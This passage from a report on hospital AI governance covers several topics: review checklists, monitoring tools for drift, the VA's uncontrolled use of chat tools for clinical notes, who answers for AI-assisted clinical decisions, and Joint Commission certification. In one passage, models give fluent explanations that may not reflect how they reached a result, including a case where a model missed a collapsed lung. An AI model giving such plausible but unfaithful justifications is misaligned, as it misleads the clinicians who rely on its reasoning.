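The option for health systems with limited capacity is the cheapest, but it could easily reproduce the problem of many hands, where IT approves the security and lawyers approve the contract, but nobody decides whether the tool is good for patients. A small hospital that chooses this option should at least name the person who makes the final decision.

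All three options use the same checklist, which has more than 70 numbered items. Organisations can shorten it for lower-risk tools. It covers some matters that FAIR-AI's questions don't, including who is liable for the final decision, how patients can seek redress, and how the hospital would remove the tool. Under the framework, organisations should also match each of their ethical principles to at least one measurable checklist question.

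The supplement also includes a template for a register of AI tools, with 22 fields, including the version, vendor, main use, degree of human oversight, risk rating, any conditions of approval, and dates of the last and next reviews. One field records whether the AI is embedded in another system, which is useful because, as with Epic's sepsis model, there may be no separate purchase to prompt a review. The register also lists rejected tools, which helps when another department asks for the same product a year later. A field for the person who can switch the tool off would improve the template further.

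The framework's developers held workshops with stakeholders and tried the checklist on real tools. *BMJ Review* (2026), a reviewer's notes on what appears to be a later manuscript of the same work, reports that project teams in a single organisation completed the checklist for three tools while thinking aloud. The tools were for identifying patients who could receive care at home, flagging urgent CT scans, and classifying infections.

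This shows whether people can understand and answer the questions. Neither this framework nor FAIR-AI has been shown to stop hospitals from adopting bad tools. One fairly inexpensive test would be to give reviewers the original documents for tools with known faults, such as the care-management score that underestimated Black patients' needs, and see how many they catch.

### Measuring performance and drift

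The supplement suggests reviewing high-risk tools 3, 6 and 12 months after launch and then every year. It suggests reviewing moderate-risk tools at 6 and 12 months and then every two years, and low-risk tools once within the first year.

Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, propose measures to track between reviews, including accuracy, harm to patients, how often clinicians override the tool, and changes in the input data. Nobody has tested their framework, but it usefully distinguishes two kinds of drift. In *data drift*, the inputs change, for example because the hospital starts treating older patients. In *concept drift*, the same inputs come to mean something different, perhaps because a new treatment has made a once dangerous blood result fairly harmless.

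A hospital can detect data drift without knowing what happened to any patient. One common measure is the *population stability index*. Staff divide patients into bands and compare each band's current share with its share when the hospital approved the tool:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose that when the tool was approved, 30% of patients were under 40, 40% were aged 40 to 69, and 30% were 70 or over. A year later the shares are 20%, 35% and 45%. The population stability index is 0.041 + 0.007 + 0.061, or about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this shift is worth investigating but isn't urgent. The index can't show whether the tool has become less accurate, since it may work equally well for older patients.

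To detect concept drift, staff have to compare predictions with outcomes, which is difficult when there are few cases. For example, a hospital might approve a tool that warns of 80% of sudden deteriorations. The hospital has 25 such cases a month and investigates whenever the tool catches fewer than 70% of them. Even if the tool hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 11% of months, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 75%. If the hospital instead checks every three months, with 75 cases per check, the yearly chance falls below 10%. But a tool that has got worse may then go unnoticed for three months or more.

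A warning that helped a patient can also look like a false alarm. If a nurse responds to the warning and the patient recovers, the record shows a warning but no deterioration. Staff therefore need to read a sample of cases as well as the totals.

### Who can stop a tool

The supplement lists events that should prompt a new evaluation: a significant drop in performance, evidence of drift or bias, an incident, a major update, a regulator's alert, or user complaints. The AI committee can then meet and decide whether to review, retrain, restrict or withdraw the tool. The checklist also requires each project team to state in advance which thresholds would trigger a new evaluation and who would respond.

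Wells and colleagues describe who approves a tool in more detail than who would withdraw it. Palama and colleagues want alerts to go to people with decision-making authority instead of staying with the engineers, which seems right. A named clinician, like the owner of the skin cancer tool, should also be able to pause a tool immediately, and the committee should then decide whether it can return. The person who pauses it should not have to prove that it is dangerous, because going back to the old way of working for a few days usually does little harm.

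### Automated checks

Software could take over some of this work. Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026), in *Audit-as-code*, propose writing governance requirements as rules that a computer checks whenever developers change a system. Each check returns pass, warn or block, with advice on what to fix. To pass, a system needs complete documents and sufficient scores for traceability and explainability. Some faults, such as a fairness gap above 0.10 or a serious leak of personal data, block it regardless of its scores.

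The researchers tested this on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, of which 409 passed. The others failed most often because evidence was missing. The researchers then tried five publicly available systems, none of them medical. An income predictor, an electricity forecaster and an image classifier passed. The checks blocked a detector of abusive comments because of its fairness gap, and a small language model partly because it leaked personal data. Both passed after the researchers fixed them.

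A simpler rule that checked only whether the documents existed let through about 41% of the scenarios with a safety fault, while the full set of checks let through none. The researchers defined a safety fault by the same limits that the checks enforce, which makes this comparison less impressive. Oddly, the overall "readiness" score rises with a system's risk rating, and the two blocked systems had the highest scores of the five.

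Hospitals could still use the idea to check simple facts. A program could compare the register with the live systems every night and flag any tool with an overdue review, no owner, or an untested version. It could not check whether the scribe's notes were good enough.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Alami and colleagues reviewed 19 published frameworks and found that 16 call for hospitals to monitor their AI. Actual practice is less consistent. In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, reported by Paige Nong and colleagues in 2025, about 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and only 44% had tested them for bias.

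The hospitals reported their own practice, so the figures don't show how thorough the tests were. The survey also predates the widespread use of AI scribes and chat tools, which are harder to test. More recently, the review *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* concluded that robust governance frameworks are still not widely established. The New South Wales health department warns in *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* that many recommended safeguards have not been tried in real health systems.

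### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, shows how a large organisation can review one AI tool carefully and overlook another with a similar use. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, spent several months examining the department's chat tools and published its findings in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

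VA staff can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. The inspectors looked at an internal application where staff shared prompts (the instructions they give a chat tool). Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

VA also has an AI scribe that drafts notes, and classed it as "high-impact" under federal policy, which meant testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and extra human oversight. It did not class the chat tools as high-impact, so they had none of these safeguards. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of individual users. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may go into a patient's record.

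Federal policy also told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, which gave the leaders some reason for their approach. But a doctor is supposed to check the note whether it comes from the scribe or from a chat tool, so it is hard to see why only one of them should need testing for the same task.

The inspectors also searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is not reassuring, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify notes that staff had written with it. If a chat tool had left a drug allergy out of a note, any report would probably have described only a medication error.

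The inspectors who reviewed VA's AI chat tools did not show that the tools had harmed anyone. The prompts that clinicians shared are only a sample, and nobody knows how often staff used them. The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes with a hallucination rate of 1.5%, in which 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The inspectors also used Copilot Chat in their investigation, with standardised prompts that they had evaluated, and checked its output against the original documents. VA's clinicians had tips on writing prompts, but nobody at VA centrally tested the prompts they shared.

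The VA does have a register, and *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on its size. But a register doesn't help much if the risk ratings ignore how staff actually use a tool. FAIR-AI's attestation might have caught this problem, because an owner with approval for general office work could not truthfully have attested that people were using the chat tools only as approved.

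After the VA Office of Inspector General sent a preliminary warning (*Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), VA gave its patient safety staff a place in AI governance and planned an AI category for safety reports. VA aims to decide by April 2027 which clinical uses of chat tools to permit and what safeguards they need. Meanwhile, it is expanding its medical AI scribe, as Robles (2026) reports in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*.

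### What small hospitals can afford

VA and Advocate Health are very large. *AI Governance*, from the non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, notes that practical guidance is especially scarce for organisations without AI teams. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals in a health system were more likely to test models locally.

Under the review schedule in *AI healthcare governance framework*, a small hospital that launched 3 high-risk, 5 moderate-risk and 12 low-risk tools in a year would have to complete 31 reviews in the first twelve months after launch. If each took two days, the reviews would fill 62 working days, or more than a quarter of one person's year, not counting the original approvals. The workload would then fall sharply, because only the three high-risk tools need a review in the second year.

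A small hospital also has too few patients for some tests, even if it can afford to run them. With five relevant cases a month, it would need 15 months to collect the 75 cases that the larger hospital in the earlier example had every quarter. Several hospitals could pool their results, but they would also have to check each site's results separately, because the Epic and hip-fracture models needed different thresholds in different places.

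Wells and colleagues suggest that smaller health systems find regional partners to help with high-risk tools. Relying entirely on someone else's evaluation is cheaper, but they warn that it can introduce bias and conflicts of interest. The other framework advises organisations with limited capacity to use only a few tools that are low risk or essential to their operations. This is probably the most realistic advice, though following it may mean that a small hospital has to turn off features that came with its record software.

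### AI agents

A hospital that approves an AI scribe knows roughly what the scribe will do, but an AI agent can carry out a task in many steps, such as reading a patient's results, ordering a follow-up test and sending the patient a message. Under FAIR-AI, an agent that does such things without human review is high risk if a mistake could affect the patient's health, so it would go to the committee. The committee would have trouble defining what it was approving, because the same agent could be fairly harmless if it can only read records but dangerous if it can also order drugs.

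The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published a framework for AI agents in October 2026. Its guiding principle is that agents need supporting evidence before they perform clinical functions and must keep performing well afterwards (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The framework includes four questions about what tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. These are sensible questions for any hospital to ask, although the AMA has an interest in keeping doctors at the centre of care.

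A hospital that follows this principle would do better to approve each task and each permission separately, since it can't rely on a single approval. For example, an agent might start by proposing new appointment times for a clerk to confirm, and get permission to rebook patients itself only after several weeks of good results. Any new permission or change to the underlying model would require a new test.

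Periodic reviews are also too slow for agents. If an agent rebooks 300 appointments a day and wrongly delays 1% of them, about 270 patients will have waited too long by the first scheduled review at three months. The hospital would need to check a sample of the agent's actions every day, limit how many it can take before a person reviews them, and log them so that staff can reverse them.

The reviewer in *BMJ Review* doubts that human-only committees can keep up with the number of requests, and expects staff to adopt tools without telling anyone if the committees fall behind. The reviewer suggests letting AI take part in approvals. An agent could reasonably check that an application is complete or look for missing evidence, which would leave the committee more time for risky cases. But the hospital would then have to enter that agent in its register and review it too.

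## Who answers for a clinical decision

A hospital committee can approve a tool for thousands of patients, but a clinician still has to decide what to do for each one and justify the decision if asked. In everyday work, the people who ask are mostly colleagues. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes how breast cancer teams explain their decisions to each other, and what happened when radiologists had to take a computer's output into account.

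### How cancer teams justify their decisions

The researchers used ethnography, watching people at work and recording what they did, whether or not it followed official procedure. They drew on three of their earlier studies, which covered radiologists in the UK breast screening programme, meetings where hospital staff plan cancer treatment, and a trial of software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays).

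In the screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms and decided whether to call her back for tests. They compared two views of the breast, used a magnifying glass and measured features with their fingers. Tiny specks of calcium can be a sign of cancer, but calcified arteries and talcum powder can look much the same, so the radiologists considered the specks' size, shape, number and distribution.

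A paper form accompanied the images. The radiographer who took them noted what the woman had said, for instance that she had pain in her left breast and her doctor thought it was muscular. The first radiologist marked the suspicious place on an outline drawing, chose "recall" or "no recall", and added a comment, which might be just the word "new". The second radiologist then added a final comment, such as "HRT related", meaning that hormone replacement therapy probably explained the feature. The two readings were supposed to be independent, but the second radiologist could read the first's entries before commenting.

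"New" is a sufficient explanation for another radiologist, who knows what to look for and why it matters, but it would mean little to a patient or a judge. Procter and colleagues compare the forms with the records of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s, which looked full of gaps to visiting sociologists but worked well for staff who knew the patients and the routines. The screening forms had to meet a higher standard, because people outside the team could also consult them if anyone later questioned a decision.

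The treatment meetings took place in the morning, before the patients arrived. The team discussed each patient in the same order:

1. The clinician responsible for the patient summarised the history.
2. A radiologist showed the images on a screen and explained them.
3. A pathologist reported what the biopsy or the removed tissue had shown, and handed over the printed report.
4. The clinician proposed the next step, or the group worked it out together.
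5. The clinician wrote the decision on a form while nurses and administrators recorded it on their own.

Anyone with relevant knowledge could interrupt. Nurses added details about the patient's life, administrators pointed out errors in the record, and a surprising result could start a debate. A clinician who proposed an unusual treatment therefore had to defend it within minutes, to people who had just seen the same evidence.

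In Bovens's terms, the meeting is a professional forum, and its great advantage is that members ask their questions before the treatment starts. But the ethnography doesn't show how often such meetings correct a mistake, and colleagues with similar training may all overlook the same thing. The fieldwork is also old, from a time when mammograms were still on film and much of the record was on paper. Procter and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that clinicians still need to justify themselves to colleagues, which seems right.

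### A row of markers on a mammogram

The software in the third study was a prototype that marked suspicious areas on a copy of each mammogram. Its designers meant it to replace the first of the two radiologists. The researchers watched radiologists use it during a clinical trial and first described the trial in *‘Repairing’ the Machine* (2003).

In one case, the software had placed a row of markers in one part of the image. The radiologist looked at what was underneath and concluded that "they're all on innocent things". In another case, a radiologist recognised a marker as a mistake the computer had made before. It had probably marked an artefact, a flaw in the image rather than anything in the breast, and the radiologist said "it's often along the edge of the film".

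A human first reader who flagged the same places would have left a comment for the second radiologist. Someone who writes "new" has already ruled out the arteries and the talcum powder, and the second reader can assume this because both learned to read mammograms in the same way. The second reader can also ask about a comment that is still puzzling. The software's markers all meant "suspicious" and came with no reasons. Procter and colleagues call this half of a pair, an assertion without the explanation that should go with it. The radiologist had to supply the explanation, even when the marker was wrong, because ignoring a warning also needs a justification. Software meant to save one radiologist's work could therefore create more for the other.

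The radiologists coped by forming an idea of how the software tended to behave, which Procter and colleagues call its "biography". The remark about the edge of the film is an example. This is a sensible way to treat an unfamiliar colleague, but each radiologist had seen only some of the cases and none knew how the software worked, so their idea of it was probably incomplete and partly wrong.

The prototype did not improve results in real use, and nobody adopted it. Procter and colleagues blame this partly on its inability to explain its output. However, it also raised many false alarms, which might have been enough to make it fail, and the study can't separate the two causes. Current software is far more accurate, but Procter and colleagues reply that even an accurate tool performs differently on different kinds of lesion and can drift, and that clinicians will still need reasons to give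 when someone questions a decision. The last point is the strongest, because telling a treatment meeting only that the computer flagged a lesion would be a poor answer, even if the computer is usually right.

### Control and understanding

It may be unfair to ask for a better answer. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, start from two conditions that many philosophers, going back to Aristotle, have set for holding someone morally responsible:

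- *The control condition.* The person had control over the decision or action, or lost it through recklessness.
- *The epistemic condition.* The person sufficiently understood the decision and its likely consequences, or failed to through negligence.

Someone who doesn't meet these conditions has an excuse. Habli, Lawton and Porter apply them to AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis in intensive care. It learned from past patients' records which treatments tended to prevent deaths. For each four-hour period, it uses 48 items from a patient's record to recommend dose ranges for fluids and for drugs that raise blood pressure. When Habli, Lawton and Porter wrote, the system's developers had tested it only on old data.

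A doctor can reject the recommended dose but has no control over how the system reaches it, and the system may have missed something obvious. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, for example, so it might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. It might also base a recommendation on a bizarre blood result that a doctor would put down to a laboratory mistake. Because it uses only the patient's current state, it could recommend sudden changes of dose that no doctor would normally make. The doctor's understanding is limited too, since even the system's designers can't fully explain many of its recommendations.

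Habli and colleagues think this leaves doctors with two bad options. Doctors can work out the treatment themselves, in which case the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly, which weakens their control and understanding.

This dilemma is real but somewhat overstated, because doctors already rely on many things they can't explain. Few could describe how a laboratory analyser measures potassium, but they know roughly how often it is wrong and when to repeat the test. "Sufficient" understanding of an AI tool could similarly mean knowing when it fails rather than how it calculates. A doctor who knows that AI Clinician doesn't account for some fluid losses can check for swelling and still give its advice some weight. But doctors often lack this kind of knowledge. Users of the original Epic sepsis model couldn't have known how many cases it missed until someone tested it. The doctor then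 has a decent excuse, and a much better one than the hospital that didn't test the tool.

Like the doctor, the developer and the engineer who certifies the system's safety each have an excuse. The developer doesn't know the ward, and the engineer can't foresee every clinical situation. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for being morally accountable for an AI system's decisions. They want developers and safety engineers to share the accountability, and they call for a wider debate about how much loss of control and understanding is acceptable before a system goes into use.

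### Why the blame still reaches the clinician

The law can hold a clinician liable for harm that an AI system helped cause. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. NHS guidance says that a health professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. In England, an injured patient would usually find it easier to sue over the doctor's negligence than to prove a defect in opaque software. The hospital normally pays, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault.

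*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* gives two reasons why this can do serious harm even if the patient gets compensation. A lawsuit can damage a doctor personally and professionally even if the employer pays, and a developer that is never liable has little reason to make its product better than the market demands.

Lawton and colleagues argue about how the law works and don't count actual cases. Their paper also isn't independent support for Habli and colleagues, because Habli, Lawton and Porter worked on both papers. Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

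Clinicians elsewhere have the same worry. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, nearly all the interviewees said that the lack of clear liability law made them less willing to rely on AI. A consultant psychiatrist said it made every AI-assisted decision "feel like standing on sand".

### Would explanations from the model solve this?

If clinicians don't understand a model's results, an obvious remedy is to add explanations to the software. Some methods describe how a model behaves in general, and others try to explain a single result, often with a heat map.

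A heat map would have helped with the marker at the edge of the film. If the bright area had covered only the film's border, the radiologist could have dismissed the marker at once. But if the marker had been on a cluster of calcium specks, a heat map would only have highlighted what the radiologist could already see. The radiologist would need to know why the specks look like cancer and not like a calcified artery, so the software would have to refer to their shape, number and distribution. Procter and colleagues recommend building explanations around such features, which clinicians already use with each other.

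An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. Some of the vision-language models in the November 2026 audit produced fluent explanations of their answers while missing a collapsed lung. Unlike the mammogram prototype, newer models can answer follow-up questions, so clinicians at a treatment meeting could now question one much as they question a pathologist. But the model's answer may be a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached the result.

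Even a perfectly accurate explanation would mainly help with the epistemic condition, because the doctor could make a better-informed choice but still couldn't change how the system works. The explanation might even increase the doctor's share of the blame, since a lawyer could point out that the doctor had seen the reasons and accepted them. Nobody can hold the model to account for a bad explanation, whereas a pathologist who misreads a slide has to face colleagues the next morning and could ultimately lose the right to practise. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability can't pass to a system that is incapable of ethical judgement. The same conclusion holds without settling what machines are capable of, because nothing a tribunal could do to a model would matter to the patient.

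Explanations are therefore useful evidence, but some person or organisation has to answer for them. Bagave and colleagues point out that the right method of explanation also depends on who needs to know what.

Two other proposals may do more for clinicians. Procter and colleagues propose turning the software's informal biography into a shared, searchable record of its past outputs, what clinicians did about them and what the patients turned out to have. Suppose the record contained 500 earlier markers along the edge of the film, only two of which were cancers. A radiologist could then dismiss a similar marker on better grounds than memory, and show an auditor why. If the record contained no similar cases, the radiologist would have a reason to distrust the software's opinion. No such record has been built by the researchers, though, and it would have gaps. When a radiologist dismisses a marker,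 the hospital may learn that it was a cancer only if the woman comes back years later. The researchers also admit that checking AI could use up some of the time it saves.

Lawton and colleagues propose changing what the software produces. A typical diabetes tool might recommend starting insulin, which the doctor can accept or reject. They suggest it could instead predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. This gives the doctor back some control and lets them both consider the patient's preferences, such as a dislike of injections, from the start. The predictions could still be wrong, and Lawton and colleagues accept that someone would have to be liable for those errors.

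### Joint accountability and the case against it

Bagave and colleagues base their case for joint accountability between clinicians and developers on the control and epistemic conditions. Even a tool that only advises affects a decision, because clinicians need training to use it and time to think about its output, and they can't see how it reached its conclusion. Since the developer's work influences what happens to the patient, the developer should help justify the decision. They also don't want to move all accountability to developers, and cite a warning that this could cause conflict between institutions and turn them against using AI. Bagave and colleagues leave open how much accountability each side should bear and how the arrangement would work in practice.

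One objection to holding everyone accountable is that each party can blame the others, leaving the patient without an answer. This concern came up in 2025 at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, a complex of more than 60 institutions. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026) held three online focus groups there with 19 participants, including clinicians, developers and patient advocates.

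The participants disagreed about accountability. One clinician argued for sharing it, saying that if a model breaks six months after launch and leads doctors to prescribe the wrong thing, a health system that wasn't monitoring the model should answer for that. Others wanted the clinician to bear most of the responsibility, since AI only supports the decision. They worried that patients wouldn't know who was responsible for their care, and that clinicians would catch fewer mistakes if they didn't have to answer for them. A bioethicist said that if the provider isn't responsible, "then the AI is responsible". That doesn't follow, because the hospital or the developer could be responsible.

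The sample is too small to show how common these views are. All the published quotations about accountability come from one group of eight people, and most of the people the researchers invited didn't take part. The arguments are still worth taking seriously, and the same study gives some support to the worry about vigilance. Clinicians at one health system had learned which buttons to click to get past Epic's sepsis alerts. But these clinicians were already responsible for their patients, so responsibility alone evidently doesn't make people attend to a tool they distrust.

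The objection to joint accountability is correct if a group answers for the whole decision and no member answers for any particular part. But accountability can also be divided among the members. The doctor would answer for examining the patient and weighing the advice, the hospital for testing and monitoring the tool, and the developer for its design and known faults. The patient would still have one person to go to, most naturally the treating doctor, who could require the others to respond. This works only if the contract obliges the developer to reply and the developer has enough records to do so.

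Patients also have to know that a tool was involved. Ulizio and colleagues found that patient advocates and ethicists generally wanted clinicians to tell patients about AI, while doctors feared spending their appointments explaining software. A new Texas law requires clinicians to disclose when they use AI in diagnosis, which partly settles the matter. A brief notice is probably enough for most patients, as long as anyone who is harmed can find out more.

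### Four kinds of responsibility

People who argue about who is responsible for a mistake may mean different things by "responsible". *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies and distinguishes four kinds of responsibility in hospital AI. The table applies them to an invented case in which software clears a CT scan that shows a blood clot in the lung, and the radiologist misses the clot too.

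| Kind of responsibility | What it covers | Question about the missed clot |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Lawsuits and regulatory action after harm | Does anyone owe the patient compensation? |
| Clinical responsibility | Clinicians' duty to review AI output and act on it | Did the radiologist read the scan properly or rely on the software? |
| Institutional governance | The hospital's duties in buying, monitoring and overseeing AI | Had the hospital checked how many clots the software misses on its own scanners? |
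| Vendor obligations | The vendor's duties on accuracy, updates and transparency | Did the vendor know of a weakness and fail to mention it? |

The answers can differ. The radiologist might have read the scan with reasonable care while the hospital had never tested the software. A court might award no damages even though the vendor had not disclosed a fault it knew about. A hospital that considers only liability could miss the failure that is easiest to correct.

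Conteh and colleagues found several studies that left responsibility unassigned. In one, software searched CT scans for lung clots that doctors weren't looking for. Radiologists were responsible for the diagnosis, but it was unclear who should answer for 12 missed cases. A study of a COVID-19 tool for chest X-rays didn't divide responsibility between the developers, the hospital's informatics staff and the treating doctor. The tool's AUC was above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in actual hospitals, and someone should have been responsible for acting on that gap. A randomised trial of a sepsis predictor also didn't specify who would be responsible if a patient was harmed.

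These examples are weaker evidence than they look. The studies mostly tested whether the tools worked, and researchers who measure accuracy have little reason to describe a hospital's lines of responsibility, so the hospitals may have had rules that went unreported. The tools could also be very beneficial. With the clot software, the share of missed cases fell from 44.8% to 2.6%, and the time to detection fell from more than five days to about an hour and a half. If radiologists stopped using it because they feared blame for the few remaining misses, patients would be much worse off.

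The review's other example is the predictive models that vendors supply with hospital record software. It says that 79% of all US hospitals use these models and that no framework exists for dividing accountability between the parties. The percentage is wrong because, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, it applies only to hospitals that use predictive models. About 65% of hospitals in the survey used them, so the true share is roughly half. The claim about frameworks is also too strong, because health systems such as Advocate Health name an owner for each tool. However, an owner inside the hospital has no authority over the vendor.

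In a 2024 survey of American hospitals that use predictive AI, 74% said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter listed four. Several bodies may notice more faults than one would, but each can also assume that another has checked. One of them has to be able to tell the radiologist how many clots the software misses.

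## Certifying hospitals' use of AI

A hospital can write down who tests each AI tool and who is responsible for it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those people do the work. Since June 2026, American hospitals have been able to pay the Joint Commission, the country's best-known hospital inspector, to check. Its certificate is voluntary and covers how a hospital manages AI, not whether any particular tool is accurate.

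### Why hospitals heed the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, a non-profit founded in 1951, inspects hospitals and other providers against its own standards. It evaluates more than 23,000 organisations and programmes, according to the Joint Commission (2025).

Hospitals take the Joint Commission's inspections seriously largely because of Medicare. A hospital must meet requirements called the Conditions of Participation before Medicare will pay for its patients' care. It can show that it meets them through accreditation by a body Medicare has approved, an arrangement known as deeming. The Joint Commission is one such body, and it bases its standards on those conditions, according to its *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* (2026). Medicare also checks the accreditor. When the Joint Commission applied to renew its approval to accredit critical access hospitals, which are small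 and mostly rural, it had to change several requirements to match Medicare's, as it told its members (Joint Commission, 2023).

A hospital doesn't lose Medicare money for lacking the Joint Commission's AI certificate, and it can get the certificate without first having the Commission's ordinary accreditation. But hospital managers already know the Commission and its methods, which gives it an advantage over a new body.

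### From guidance to certificate

The Joint Commission had already tried something similar for data. Its *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification for Hospitals* (2023) describes a certificate for hospitals that reuse patients' records, for example to develop algorithms. The certificate covers removing patients' identities, controlling the data, limiting its use, validating algorithms, informing patients and overseeing the whole process.

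In September 2024, the Joint Commission brought together groups from across healthcare to discuss guidance on AI, and it surveyed the hospitals it accredits. In June 2025 it partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which had published a model card for vendors. They released their first guidance on 17 September 2025, according to CHAI (2025). CHAI then developed more detailed playbooks through workshops with over 100 healthcare organisations and published them in May 2026. The certification followed in early June.

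Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, announced on 29 July that it was the first to earn the certificate, and the trade press reported the award in August. The announcement opens with a summary, labelled "AI generated", that tells patients they can ask their care team how AI may support their care.

### What an assessor could ask to see

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the 2025 guidance from Joint Commission and CHAI, has seven elements, which the certification condenses into five areas. The table combines these areas with the guidance. Its last column gives examples of suitable evidence, some inferred from what hospitals are supposed to do.

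| Area | What the hospital should do | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Have a written AI policy for the whole organisation, put someone with technical expertise in charge, and keep the board informed | The policy, the inventory of tools, committee minutes and the latest report to the board |
| Data management | Encrypt patient data, control who sees it, and limit what vendors may do with it | Access logs, security tests and a vendor's data agreement |
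| Risk and bias reduction | Record each tool's risks, ask vendors how they tested for bias, and check on local patients | The risk rating, the vendor's model card and local results for different groups of patients |
| Monitoring | Test tools regularly, and more often if they influence clinical decisions | The monitoring plan, recent results and a record of what staff did about a bad one |
| Transparency, education and training | Tell patients when AI directly affects their care, and train staff on the tools they use | Patient notices, consent forms where relevant, training records and conversations with staff |

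The governance requirements are fairly easy to check. The lawyer Tonoc Bonilla (2026) explains that the policy must state which tools it covers and which uses it permits or prohibits. An assessor could compare that list with what staff do. At Veterans Affairs, for example, a rule on using general chat tools for clinical notes would have let an assessor ask whether staff followed it.

The guidance is stronger on data agreements than on the accuracy of the tool itself. For data agreements, a hospital should consider reserving the right to audit its vendors and penalise those that break the agreement. This would make the hospital a forum in Bovens's sense. For accuracy, hospitals should "request" information on how the vendor tested the tool, and ask whether the vendor is willing to tune or validate it on suitable patients. A hospital that asks has followed the guidance even if the vendor declines.

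The wording on bias checks leaves the most room for interpretation. Hospitals should identify and address bias "when possible", and a hospital that doesn't record ethnicity could fairly say that a comparison by ethnicity isn't possible. The guidance also sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum difference between groups. Its writers call it high-level, and CHAI intends each organisation to interpret the playbooks in its own context. That flexibility makes sense for a document that covers both a billing program and a sepsis alert, but it leaves each hospital to set its own thresholds. An assessor can reasonably require the hospital to have set them before seeing the results.

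### Following one tool through Hackensack Meridian

Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, described the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). He was responsible for much of what the assessor examined, so he has a reason to make the process sound demanding. But his account is specific, and it matches how the Joint Commission inspects hospitals.

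The main method is the "tracer". The assessor picked an AI tool from the health system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the contract, the data used to evaluate it, the steps taken to introduce it and the reasons for its risk rating. The contract, with one of the system's biggest corporate partners, was long and heavily negotiated. The assessor then asked users whether and how they relied on the tool. An emergency nurse said its output was another data point, like a patient's white blood cell count.

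This is better than the AstraZeneca audit in one important respect, because the assessor chose what to examine. The interviews are also useful because they can uncover problems that contracts and policies would not show, such as staff clicking past a tool's alerts, as some Texas clinicians did with Epic's. A nurse might admit this to an assessor, but perhaps not while the managers are seeking a certificate.

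A tracer also reveals more when the assessor follows more tools, but Klein doesn't say how many to follow. Suppose a hospital has 100 tools and manages ten of them badly. An assessor who follows five at random has about a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten. Following 20 raises the chance to about 90%. Neither sample would include tools that are missing from the inventory.

Healthcare Dive reports that certification took Hackensack Meridian three weeks, but that it had already used its internal governance framework for four years. The assessor was therefore checking an established system, and a hospital without one should expect to need far longer.

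### Certified processes and untested models

The Joint Commission's assessment is a governance audit. The commission does not validate or certify individual products, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes. An assessor may read the results of a technical audit, but the hospital or its vendor must conduct that audit.

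A hospital using the care-management score that underestimated Black patients' needs could therefore have earned a certificate, because nobody in the process would have compared the scores with how ill the patients were.

There is still a good argument for certifying processes. Hospitals add and update tools constantly, so a test of every model would soon be out of date, while a hospital with sound procedures should also catch faults in the next tool it buys. The certificate is reasonable evidence that a hospital has a way of looking for faults. It provides very little evidence that the hospital's AI is accurate, though patients may well take it to mean that.

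### URAC's accreditation

URAC, a non-profit accreditor founded in 1990, launched its own AI accreditation programme in September 2025. It is less well known to patients than the Joint Commission, but it accredits many pharmacies and health insurers. Unlike the Joint Commission, it accredits companies that develop AI as well as organisations that use it, and a company can apply as both a developer and a user.

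| | Joint Commission | URAC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | US hospitals and health systems | Users of AI, such as hospitals and insurers, and developers |
| What it examines | How the organisation governs, monitors and explains its use of AI | Similar matters for users; for developers, also how they build, train and test models |
| How | An assessor follows tools through documents and staff interviews | Applicants submit documents, and a review board judges an anonymised application |
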